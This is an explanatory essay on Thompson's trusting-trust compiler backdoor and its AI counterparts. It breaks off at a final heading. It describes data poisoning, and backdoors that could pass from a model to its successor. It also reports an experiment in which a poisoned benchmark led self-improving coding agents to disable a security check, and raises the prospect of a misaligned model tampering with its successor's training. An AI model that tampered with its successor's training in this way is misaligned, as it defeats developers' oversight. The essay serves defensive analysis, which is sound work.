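# The Trusting Trust Problem in AI: Whether a System Can Be Trusted When Its Tools May Be Compromised

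## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler attack

The trusting trust problem is the question of whether a computer system can be trusted when the tools used to build it may be secretly compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the problem its name in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He explained how a programmer could tamper with one tool so that every later copy carried the tampering too, even though all the source code was clean.

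Thompson's attack targeted ordinary software. Developers of AI systems depend on a longer toolchain, meaning all the programs, libraries and machines that turn source code or data into a running system. They build a modern model with training frameworks, specialized compilers and chips, and train it partly on data that other models produced. AI agents write much of the code around it. Someone who inspects only the finished model, or only its source code, is relying on all of these. How far Thompson's result applies to them depends on how his attack works.

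### Compilers and their ancestors

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read and change. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of instructions that the processor can carry out.

The compiler is itself an executable, so somebody had to compile it. On Unix, the C compiler was written in C, and its maintainers built each new version with the version they already had. The first version had to be built another way, for instance with a translator written in another language. The compiler on a given machine is thus the product of both its source code and the older compiler that translated it, which was built with an older compiler still.

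Security reviewers usually read source code and assume that the executable does what the source specifies. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls an executable "corrupted" when that assumption fails, whether by accident or by design. Thompson used deliberate corruption to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or situation, called the trigger. In his demonstration, the backdoor was in the Unix login program and the trigger was a secret password.

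### The three steps of the lecture

Thompson began with an old student puzzle, writing a program that prints its own source code. The program can't simply contain its full text in quotation marks, because it would then be longer than the text it quotes. Instead, it can store its body once, as data, and use the data twice. Thompson's example holds a long list of characters. It prints the list first as numbers, which reproduces the data, and then as text, which reproduces the rest of the program. He later relied on two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write one, and they can carry any amount of extra material that gets copied along with them.

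Thompson next described how a compiler can retain information after it has been removed from the source. C programmers type a backslash followed by the letter n to stand for a new line, and the compiler has to replace those two characters with the numeric code for a new line. The compiler's source defined this replacement circularly, with a line that returns backslash-n when it finds a backslash and an n. The line works because the older compiler that translates it already contains the number.

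Suppose a maintainer now wants to add backslash-v for the vertical tab. The old compiler rejects any source that uses the new symbol, so the maintainer first writes the number 11, the standard code for a vertical tab, compiles the source, and installs the result. The maintainer can then replace the 11 with backslash-v itself, which makes the definition circular. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler puts it into the next one. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

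The attack combines the two ideas. Thompson changed the compiler so that it checked its input for two patterns. If the input matched the login program, the compiler produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or a fixed one Thompson had chosen. If the input matched the compiler's own source, the compiler used the self-reproducing technique to add both changes to its output. After compiling the altered source once and installing the result, Thompson could restore the clean source, and the altered compiler would put the changes back at every rebuild, just as it would the number 11. A trusting-trust attack is a compromise in a build tool that inserts itself into later copies of the tool even though their source code is clean.

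### Two generations of a tampered compiler

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. The programmer Russ Cox then asked him for the code and ran the original on an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix. Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) records the size of each compiler it produced.

| Compiler used | Source code compiled | Result | Size in bytes |
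|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean compiler | 10,724 |
| Clean | Altered | Altered compiler | 12,918 |
| Altered | Clean | Altered compiler, first generation | 12,918 |
| First generation | Clean | Altered compiler, second generation | 12,918 |

The first generation differed from its parent in six bytes, only because the compiler stored the source file's name in its output. The second generation matched the first exactly. Cox then installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as administrator with the secret password.

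Let c(s, b) be the executable that compiler b produces from source s. Let s be the clean compiler source, G the clean compiler and E the altered one. Then c(s, G) = G and, once the file name stops changing, c(s, E) = E. The same source code therefore has two stable executables, and which one a machine has depends on which one it had before.

An administrator who suspects the compiler on that machine can read s but will find no backdoor, because s doesn't contain one. Recompiling s produces E again. Many compiler projects compile a second time and compare the results to catch mistakes, but Wheeler points out that a malicious compiler can pass this test. In Cox's run, the two generations were identical bit for bit. A match shows that the compiler reproduces itself consistently, which a compiler with a backdoor can also do if the backdoor copies itself without error.

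Ordinary testing of the login program would not reveal the attack either, unless the tester happened to enter the secret password, because the program otherwise accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones. Comparison with a clean copy would have shown a difference of 2,194 bytes, but an administrator who has only E has nothing to compare it with. (Wheeler's countermeasure solves this by using an independent compiler.) The remaining option is to read the executable itself, which is impractical for a compiler of industrial size. Wheeler adds that Thompson's demonstration also tampered with the disassembler, which turns an executable back into readable instructions. The code that Cox ran alters only the compiler and the login program, so any change to the disassembler must have been separate. To avoid discovery, that code switches the attack off whenever someone uses the compiler's option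 to print the source text after its first processing stage, which would show the inserted lines.

Cox was most surprised by how short the attack code was, at 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. He had imagined elaborate pattern matching deep inside the compiler, but the code simply substituted text as the compiler read in the source. He wrote a similar attack for the modern Go compiler, and it also survived a rebuild from clean source.

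### From Multics to Bell Labs

The idea was about ten years older than the lecture. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell published an evaluation for the US Air Force of Multics, by their account the most secure operating system then on the market. As they recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they showed that an attacker could patch "trap doors", an older term for backdoors, directly into the system's executables. One remedy was for customers to recompile everything themselves, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code for that purpose. But a trap door in the compiler could insert trap doors into the operating system during the recompilation. It could also detect when the compiler was compiling itself and copy itself into the new compiler.

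Karger and Schell described the compiler trap door but did not build one. They did plant an ordinary trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, and they confirmed that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Although their report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. This was evidence that a tampered executable could pass through a manufacturer's quality checks to a customer, but it did not test self-reproduction, which Thompson later demonstrated. His lecture credits only an unknown Air Force document, and Karger and Schell later gave him a copy of their report so that he could correct the reference.

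Thompson's code dates from the year before June 1975, judging by the Unix features it needs and the file's timestamps. He arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of the altered compiler. Accounts of what followed differ. Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, wrote in a 1982 message, *Joy of reproduction*, that the attack lasted several months, until someone happened to copy in a clean executable from another system. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the attack through some technical effect and never found out what it was. Cox, who compared many tellings, concludes that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself and eventually got rid of the problem. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack.

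These versions can be partly reconciled if the group saw a symptom and removed it without understanding the cause. Thompson told Cox that the growth came from a simple bug that added an extra zero byte to a string at every generation. The surviving code does not have this bug. If the one known deployment was detected, it was because of a mistake that Thompson later corrected, and in none of the accounts did anyone find it by reading source code. The case is therefore weak evidence about how long a more carefully written version would go undetected.

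There is also no good evidence that the attack left Bell Labs. Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the US National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time. According to a later rumour, someone used the backdoor at another company by logging in as "kt". Cox rejects this because the altered login program accepts the secret password only for an account that already exists.

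### Three conditions for passing on a compromise

The compiler is an unusual program, and it is worth asking which of its features the attack needs. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, answer this for build tools in general, in the course of carrying out the attack through a tool that does no compiling at all. A tool can pass a compromise to its successors when it meets three conditions, the successor conditions:

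1. The people building the system must trust a copy of the tool before they rebuild it from source.
2. An earlier copy must modify the newly built copy.
3. The modified copy must later do the same job.

Thompson's compiler meets all three conditions. Nobody could compile the C compiler's source without first trusting some C compiler, and on Unix that was the installed one. The installed compiler generated its replacement from the source text rather than just modifying it. Once installed, the new compiler translated the login program and, in time, the next compiler. Without the second condition, the compromise would disappear when the compromised compiler was replaced, and without the third it would reach only one more generation.

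An attack can fail even when these conditions are met. Thompson's compiler had to identify its own source, which it did by looking for a few distinctive lines of text. Malka and colleagues observe that a large enough change to a compiler's source could end such an attack without exposing it. A maintainer who tidied up the lines Thompson's compiler looked for would have ended the attack without knowing it existed. The code would also have failed on the previous edition of Unix, because the part of the compiler that carried the attack skipped any file that did not begin with a certain character, and the compiler's own source did not begin with it.

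Maintainers can also break the loop deliberately. The Go project builds each version of its compiler with an earlier release, back to one written in C, and anyone can repeat the whole sequence. Cox argues that a backdoor that exists only in an executable would be exposed by this process. But the sequence still starts with somebody's C compiler, so users have to place some of their trust in that compiler instead.

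### Thompson's moral

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must be sound for the system to be secure. Before Thompson's lecture, a careful administrator might have included the operating system and the login program. Because of the attack, the base must also include the compiler that built them and the earlier compilers used to build it.

The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of hidden code. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he wrote, especially code from companies that employ people like him. Nobody meets this standard if it is taken literally, because even a programmer who writes every line needs a machine and some existing tool to start from. His narrower claim, that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted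 code, follows from his demonstration if the user examines only the source code.

Thompson also thought that the compiler was only an example. He could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, which translates low-level code, a loader, which places a program in memory, or even microcode, the built-in routines with which a processor carries out its instructions. He argued that tampering is harder to find at lower levels, and that a well-made alteration to microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". He demonstrated nothing below the compiler, so this was a judgement, but it is worth taking seriously because the software used to inspect any layer of a computer runs on the layers underneath.

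## How the argument carries over to AI, and where it stops

Thompson had to tamper with only one program, because the same C compiler built both the login program and the next C compiler. AI development has no such central program. Developers make a model in stages, using different tools at each stage and more and more help from earlier models, so it isn't obvious which tool or model, if any, plays the compiler's role.

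### From data to a running model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. To build one, developers first collect trillions of tokens from web pages, books and public code. They add text written by other models and filter out what looks useless or harmful, using AI models for some of the filtering.

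Engineers write the training code, which specifies the model's structure and how it is trained. The code depends on a framework, a large library such as PyTorch that supplies the mathematical operations, and the framework depends on further libraries from the chip manufacturers. Random numbers set the model's starting values and shuffle the data. An attacker can exploit the shuffling. Before publishing *ML models must also think about trusting trust* on Light Blue Touchpaper, security researchers subverted a model by manipulating the order of its training data.

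The largest models train on thousands of specialized chips at once. At each step, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs with the same code and data usually end with different weights unless engineers take special care to prevent this.

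At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favour whatever earns a high score. Other models often take part, such as a teacher that writes the example answers or a grader that scores the new model's attempts.

Engineers then prepare the model for use. A deep-learning compiler turns it into fast code for particular hardware, and engineers often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Serving software loads the result, adds the developer's instructions to each request, and picks the output token by token, usually using random numbers again. If the model will work as an agent, extra code lets it edit files, run programs and call other tools.

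### How much of the work AI agents do

Agents now do much of the programming at the leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

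An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they can merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs were presumably accidental, so the result doesn't measure how often Claude would catch a flaw that another copy of Claude had inserted on purpose.

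OpenAI has published figures on AI use rather than authorship. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports near-universal use of the company's coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens measure the volume of text, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 80%.

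The newest outside evidence is a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes its main findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Staff said the gain came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an informal poll in which employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate.

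Humans still direct AI development, but that offers little reassurance against an attack like Thompson's. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Unix compiler had no autonomy, and a maintainer typed the command each time it compiled its successor. Thompson's attack required only that the old compiler be used to compile the new one.

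### What takes the compiler's place

| In Thompson's attack | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and settings | Nobody can read all the data, and models wrote some of it |
| Compiler | The training process, including its tools and any models that supply data, scores or code | It is many programs, and developers change them often |
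| Executable | The weights, and the compiled code that runs them | No tool turns weights back into readable logic |
| Login program | Whatever a compromised model produces, such as software or advice | The harm may look like an ordinary error |
| Self-compilation | A model helping to make its successor | The old model influences the new weights but does not write them out |

Writers who apply Thompson's lecture to AI put different things in the compiler's place. The Light Blue Touchpaper researchers use a deep-learning compiler. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, uses a code-writing language model, with a programmer's request as the source and the generated program as the output. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, use a coding agent that rewrites itself. The choice matters because a self-modifying agent builds its own replacement, which a deep-learning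 compiler does not normally do.

### Three routes into a model

**Ordinary tools.** A compromised framework, chip or deep-learning compiler can alter a model, and researchers have demonstrated several such attacks in the laboratory. The Light Blue Touchpaper post concludes that trust in a model requires assured provenance (a record of origin) for the model, its tools, its training data and the order of that data. But most of these tools don't modify their own replacements, so they fail the second successor condition. For example, recompiling the model with a clean deep-learning compiler would end an attack made through a compromised one.

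Thompson's argument carries over to other parts of AI by analogy, but it applies directly to conventional compilers, because AI systems run on the same kind of software that he attacked. Much of PyTorch, for example, is written in C++ and has to be compiled. A C++ compiler that carried Thompson's attack could recognize a framework's source just as his recognized the login program's, and it would also infect later C++ compilers.

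**Training data.** A model can influence its successor by writing training examples, grading answers or deciding which documents to keep. This route can meet all three successor conditions. Developers use the older model because they trust it, its output changes the new weights, and the new model may become the next teacher or grader. Experiments have shown that, under limited conditions, some traits pass from teacher to student even through data that seem unrelated to them.

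A model can affect its successor through code, without contributing to the training data, by writing a data filter or approving a change to the grading program. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training unless safeguards stopped it. They thought that current models probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but might soon acquire them. Given the pace METR has since measured, models may not lack these abilities for much longer.

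The code route gives defenders one advantage, because people can read the code. The volume of new code limits this advantage, and so does using one model family to both write and review code.

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning, the insertion of malicious training examples, above other ways of compromising a model. Outsiders can plant text on public websites without breaking into a developer's systems, and in an experiment they cite, 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the later training stages generally takes an insider, who could study the filters first and might find the data less closely vetted. By comparison, they consider direct changes to the weights easy to detect. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in error that engineers would notice when comparing against their saved records.

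Both examples are crude sabotage. Someone who edited the weights to add a backdoor, while preserving the model's ordinary performance, would leave neither sign. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who swaps in a separately poisoned model, and they recommend signing and checking the weights at every stage. They consider attacks that slow development through bugs in the training infrastructure quite plausible, but leave them out of scope. Their ranking is therefore a good guide to what an outside attacker would probably try first, but a much weaker guide to Thompson's question of whether an attack could stay hidden longer in data or in tools.

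### Weights are harder to read than executables

The best argument that AI makes the problem worse is that a neural network is harder to inspect than an executable. A patient expert could at least have found Thompson's backdoor in the executable. Itay Yona makes the comparison in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, arguing that a neural network executes code even though it looks like tables of numbers. He illustrates this with the movfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program to use a single type of machine instruction. The rewritten program carries out the same algorithm, but its instructions no longer resemble it. Training likewise produces weights that carry out a procedure nobody wrote and nobody can yet fully recover.

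Yona concludes that security requires mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what networks compute. Until it succeeds, he argues, anyone with write access to the weights could plant a backdoor, even in a model whose developers had otherwise solved alignment. McDanel raises a similar concern about code generation. A compromised model might write exploitable code only when it encounters a particular copyright notice or author's name, and a reviewer who found the flaw might dismiss it as a hallucination or poor programming. He proposes comparing the output of several independently trained models.

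I find no reason to doubt the point about inspection, but it supports only part of the analogy.

Yona and McDanel both explain how a flaw could stay hidden in a model, but neither explains how it would get into the next model. A model's opacity also hampers the attacker. Thompson knew exactly what his 99 lines of C would do, but someone who poisons public data, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", can't be sure that the poison will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

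Yona also thought that, for the foreseeable future, no AI system would be able to hide its weights from a defender the way a tampered disassembler can hide a backdoor. The possibility that one could looks less remote now that AI agents write most of the code at a leading developer, presumably including some of the code for examining models.

### Nothing guarantees that a hidden trait is copied

For Thompson's altered compiler E and the clean source s, c(s, E) = E, so each generation reproduced the last exactly. Let T stand for a training run, d for the data, k for the code and tools, and r for the random choices. The next model is then

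M′ = T(d, k, r).

The current model M does not appear in this formula, so it can affect M′ only by changing d or k, and its influence has to survive everything else that goes into them. Developers also routinely change the data and the code between generations, and often the model's structure. A large enough change could end an attack by accident, as it could with a compiler.

A compromise can continue even if M′ differs from M, as long as M′ has the hidden trait and a tendency to pass it on. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation passes on the trait with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the trait lasts n generations is then pⁿ. If p is 0.9, that chance is about 35% after ten generations but 81% after two, and two may be all an attacker needs. For Thompson's compiler, p was practically 1 as long as the lines it searched for stayed the same. Nobody has a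 comparable figure for a frontier model.

Schneier and Raghavan are more confident about inheritance. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay first published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, they argue that "each training phase compounds prior compromises" and call this Thompson's attack all over again. The essay cites no experiment for the claim. Its examples mostly concern a running agent, whose conversation history or stored results can carry a malicious instruction from one step to the next. An operator can clear that history, though this also loses the context. Thompson's victims could not discard the infected compiler, because they needed it for the rebuild.

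Roesner and Kohno tested persistence directly, using three coding agents that repeatedly score themselves on a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and then rewrite their own instructions or tools, while the underlying model stays fixed. The researchers supplied a poisoned benchmark whose tasks an agent could pass only by switching off a standard security check on web connections. Two of the agents, essentially unmodified, later omitted the check in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks that gave them no reason to. The attack worked on the third only after the researchers changed its self-improvement instructions, and then with only one of the three models they tried.

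After further rounds on a clean benchmark, the contaminated agents still wrote insecure code in 28 to 30 of 30 attempts. A benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison cut this to 8 of 30 in one agent and to none in the other two. So the contamination can outlast its cause, as Thompson's did, although this attack is far less dependable than his.

It persisted for a different reason, though. Thompson's compiler reinserted the attack when it compiled clean source. In these agents, the bad instruction or tool stayed in place because no test penalized it, and anyone who read the agent's instructions could have found it. One agent had a review committee of three AI judges, which let the change through because it raised the benchmark score. That was a serious failure of review, but unlike Thompson's attack, the problem was visible in the source.

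Noise and constant change also make defense harder. Wheeler's countermeasure compares two executables bit for bit, which works only if untampered builds are identical. When two untampered training runs produce different weights, a difference between them is not evidence of tampering. Changing the pipeline may also offer less protection against a capable model. Thompson's compiler could only look for fixed lines of text, but a capable model trying to influence its successor could read the new training code and adapt.

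Schneier and Raghavan also write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. One reader of the essay objected that a system can be more reliable than its parts, since people depend on hospitals and governments made up of unreliable humans. The objection is fair, and McDanel's proposal to compare models relies on the same idea. That idea works if the parts fail independently. But models that learned from the same public data, or from one another's output, may share a hidden flaw, which comparing them would not reveal.

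## A proof that a compiler can be checked with a second compiler

In Ritchie's account, the Bell Labs attack ended when somebody happened to copy in a clean compiler from another system. A method called diverse double-compiling can expose such an attack without a clean copy of the same compiler. It needs only a different compiler that can compile the same source code and that the attacker has not corrupted in a matching way. The programmer Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a short posting in 1998. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 conference paper and then in his dissertation, where he proved that it works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers.

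### Two compilations and a comparison

Suppose a supplier distributes a compiler as an executable, A, and says that it comes from the source code sₐ. The supplier made A with an earlier compiler, its parent, whose source code is sₚ. The parent is often just an older version of A. To check A, an investigator picks an unrelated compiler T and takes three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with T, which gives stage 1 = c(sₚ, T).
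2. Compile the suspect's source with stage 1, which gives stage 2 = c(sₐ, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

If the two files are identical, A is a faithful translation of sₐ, given some assumptions about T and the source code. The investigator never runs A or its parent during these steps, so a backdoor in either one can't affect the result.

Thompson's compiler, for example, was its own parent, so sₚ and sₐ are both the clean source s. G is again the clean executable and E the altered one. Suppose an investigator has found an independent compiler T for 1970s C, and T compiles s into a file X.

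| Operation | If the installed compiler is G | If the installed compiler is E |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild s with the installed compiler | G, a match | E, also a match |
| Compile s with T | X | X |
| Compile s with X | G | G |
| Compare that result with the installed compiler | Identical | Different (10,724 bytes against 12,918) |

The ordinary rebuild never exposed the attack because it gives a match in both columns. X behaves as s specifies, and s specifies a clean compiler, so X has no backdoor to pass on.

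Wheeler still recommends doing the ordinary rebuild first, as a control. If it fails, the investigator is missing some input to the original build. Wheeler found that this happens often, for instance because an organization's records are incomplete. A difference as small as the stored file name in Cox's run would cause a false alarm.

### Why the two compilers can produce different code

X and G are different files, because T and the Unix compiler would choose different machine instructions for the same source. Yet both produce the same file when they compile s. Wheeler explains this with a tiny C program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result. Two working compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4. The same reasoning applies to compilers, whose output is an executable. X and G both follow the translation rules written in s, so they produce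 the same output for the same input.

This is also why one compilation isn't enough. The file c(s, T) would differ from G even if nobody had tampered with either compiler. The investigator would then have to show that two different executables always behave alike, and no procedure can decide that for every pair of programs. If one could, two programs could run it on themselves and behave differently whenever its output was "equivalent". With a second compilation, the investigator only has to check whether two files are identical, which is trivial.

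This works only if the output is fully determined. In another of Wheeler's examples, a C program reads a whole number, adds one and prints the result. Under any correct compiler it must print 6 when given 5, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may vary between compilers, because the C standard guarantees only 16-bit integers. A compiler whose source relies on behavior the standard leaves open may fail the comparison even if nobody has tampered with it.

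A compiler's output can also vary from run to run. Some compilers use random numbers when choosing between optimizations, and some Java compilers order part of their output by memory addresses that change each time. Investigators can often remove the variation. For example, GCC, a widely used free compiler, lets the user fix the random seed.

### The three proofs

Wheeler's main proof shows that if A is identical to stage 2, then A does exactly what sₐ specifies and nothing else. Apart from definitions, the proof assumes that T accurately translates sₚ and that sₚ, once accurately translated, is a compiler that accurately translates sₐ. Stage 1 is therefore an accurate translation of sₚ, so it translates sₐ accurately. Its output, stage 2, corresponds exactly to sₐ, and so does A if the two are identical.

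Another proof shows that uncorrupted compilers pass the test, which would be useless if they usually failed. It assumes that a parent compiler faithful to sₚ compiled sₐ to produce A. It also assumes that the parent program is deterministic and portable when it compiles sₐ, so that it gives the same output every time on every machine involved. Under these assumptions, A and stage 2 are always identical. A mismatch therefore proves that at least one assumption is false, though it doesn't show which. The suspect or T may be corrupt, or someone may have used a different build setting.

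The last proof covers the common case in which an even older compiler built the parent. If that compiler translated sₚ accurately, the parent is faithful to sₚ, so the investigator no longer has to assume that it is.

Determinism is needed only to avoid false alarms. The proof that a match is meaningful does not assume determinism, and T itself can be nondeterministic as long as it translates sₚ correctly.

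Wheeler also defines "trusted" narrowly. Something is trusted if there is justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect this particular test. T may be slow, incomplete and full of bugs, and may even contain backdoors aimed at other programs, as long as it translates one program accurately. But the same standard applies to the operating systems, the program that compares the files, and the way the investigator obtained the files.

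A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If somebody wrote a backdoor openly into sₐ, a faithful translation will contain it. Reviewers therefore have to read both sₐ and sₚ, which is still far easier than reading executables. If a compiler is its own parent, they have only one source to read.

Wheeler first wrote his proofs by hand but found them hard to check or amend, so he switched to an automated prover, prover9, and passed its proofs to a separate program called ivy. Ivy only checks each step of a proof, and its developers had proved that it does so soundly. Another tool confirmed that the assumptions did not contradict each other. These checks don't show that the assumptions hold for a particular compiler on a particular machine, so the investigator has to establish that.

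### Trials on real compilers

Wheeler tried the method on tcc (a small C compiler), two small Lisp compilers and GCC. One of the Lisp compilers was deliberately corrupt, and the method detected the corruption as expected.

Wheeler had more trouble with the uncompromised compilers. With tcc, he ran into a problem with high-precision floating-point constants and a defect in how the compiler handled the sign of certain 8-bit values. The comparison exposed this defect, showing that tcc had failed to compile itself correctly even though nobody had attacked it. GCC was harder still. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, made many failed attempts that they had expected to succeed before they got the method to work. The obstacles included the directory that held the build results, an obsolete form of a standard Unix command, and a support library called libiberty.

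The GCC result is good evidence that an uncorrupted compiler of industrial size can pass the check. The evidence that the check catches corrupt compilers is weaker, because the trials included only one, a small compiler whose corruption was known beforehand. Confidence that it would catch others comes mostly from the proof, so it depends on how well T and its environment meet the proof's assumptions.

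### How an attacker could pass the test

The most direct way to defeat the check is to corrupt the second compiler, T, as well. Silva and Pereira (2025) object in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that the method makes an undetected backdoor less likely but can't rule it out, because Thompson's backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised.

But the attacker would have to match the two compromises precisely. When T compiled the clean source, it would have to produce a stage 1 that then compiled clean source into a bit-for-bit copy of E. If T carried some unrelated backdoor, the investigator would see that stage 2 differed from E. If the investigator repeated the test with other compilers, the attacker would need to have corrupted all of them.

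If T's developers once used the suspect compiler to build T, the suspect could have inserted a trigger in T that recognizes the suspect's source. Wheeler thinks this would be hard because developers usually first build a new compiler early in its life, when an attacker may not know it exists. He suggests choosing a T that shares no ancestry with the suspect and is preferably much older, since a compiler from before the suspect existed is unlikely to contain a trigger for it. The investigator then has to confirm that the copy really is old, for instance by comparing copies that different people have kept. An organization could also write its own T and keep it secret, so that an attacker cannot prepare for it.

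T is used to check the suspect compiler rather than replace it because T might be too slow or limited for daily use. Replacing the suspect would also give attackers a reason to corrupt T instead. If T is only a check, they have to corrupt both compilers.

An attacker can also tamper with the software around the compilers instead of the compilers themselves. Malka and colleagues carried out their attack through strip, a utility that removes unneeded data from executables. A tampered strip on the investigator's machine would violate the assumption about the environment. Running the test on a different operating system and processor reduces this risk.

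An attacker could also put the backdoor in the compiler's source, hope that reviewers miss it for one release, and delete it in the next. The newer source would then be clean, but the parent compiler's source, sₚ, would still contain the backdoor, so reviewers have to read sₚ too.

### Independent tools can share faults

An experiment from the 1980s, recounted by Wheeler, gives reason for caution about checking tools against each other. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program side by side and taking a majority vote, assuming that separately written versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with programs that different developers had written to the same specification. They ran a million test inputs, representing about 20 years of use, and found that programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures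 were independent. One plausible reason is that different developers find the same parts of a specification difficult.

Wheeler argues that his method escapes this problem. Programs in a voting system have to agree on every input they might receive, but in his method the only input that matters is one pair of source files. Two teams also wouldn't write a self-copying backdoor by mistake. The one exception he allows is when both compilers happen to mistranslate the source in the same way, because the files will then match and nobody will notice the error.

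This is persuasive about accidents. Deliberate attacks depend on who could get access to both compilers, and an experiment on programmers' mistakes can't show that. The experiment applies more directly to McDanel's proposal to compare code from several AI models, since programmers ask models for all kinds of things.

### Verified compilers

A different response to Thompson is to prove that a compiler is correct. The best-known example is CompCert, which translates a large subset of C. Its developers wrote most of it in the language of Coq, a proof assistant (a program for writing formal proofs that a computer can check step by step). They proved that the assembly code CompCert produces always has the same meaning as its source.

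This theorem covers CompCert as written in Coq, but users run an executable that other tools made from it. Silva and Pereira point out that all the guarantees become void if somebody has compromised that executable. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, partly closes this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the resulting machine code. Users still have to trust the proof assistant, the formal description of the processor, and the processor itself.

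The second compiler, T, can be a verified one. Verified compilers often lack optimizations because these are hard to prove correct, which makes them less attractive for production. Wheeler notes that this doesn't matter if the compiler is used only as T.

Silva and Pereira propose checking each translation instead of the compiler. Their compiler, Charon, uses the numbering that Kurt Gödel devised for his incompleteness theorems. Each position in an expression gets a prime number, and each symbol gets an exponent. If the exponents for *a*, + and *b* are 4, 3 and 7, then *a* + *b* becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷, or 33,750,000. Each whole number has only one prime factorization, so changing the expression changes the number. Charon calculates one number from the source code and another from the low-level code, and an extra instruction in the low-level code would make the two numbers differ.

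The method handles only a subset of C without pointer arithmetic, which excludes most existing compilers. The program that calculates the numbers is also an executable, so it could be compromised too, although the rules are simple enough for several people to implement separately.

### A small checker for a large proof

As Ivy and Coq illustrate, a simple program can check a proof that may have taken enormous effort to find. The software that searches for the proof can therefore stay outside the trusted computing base.

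Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is built around this idea. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes its two layers. A large program called the elaborator translates what people or AI models write, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A bug in the elaborator may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.

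The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's has had some. Slides from Lean (2026) list alternative kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### Checking 17 million lines from an AI

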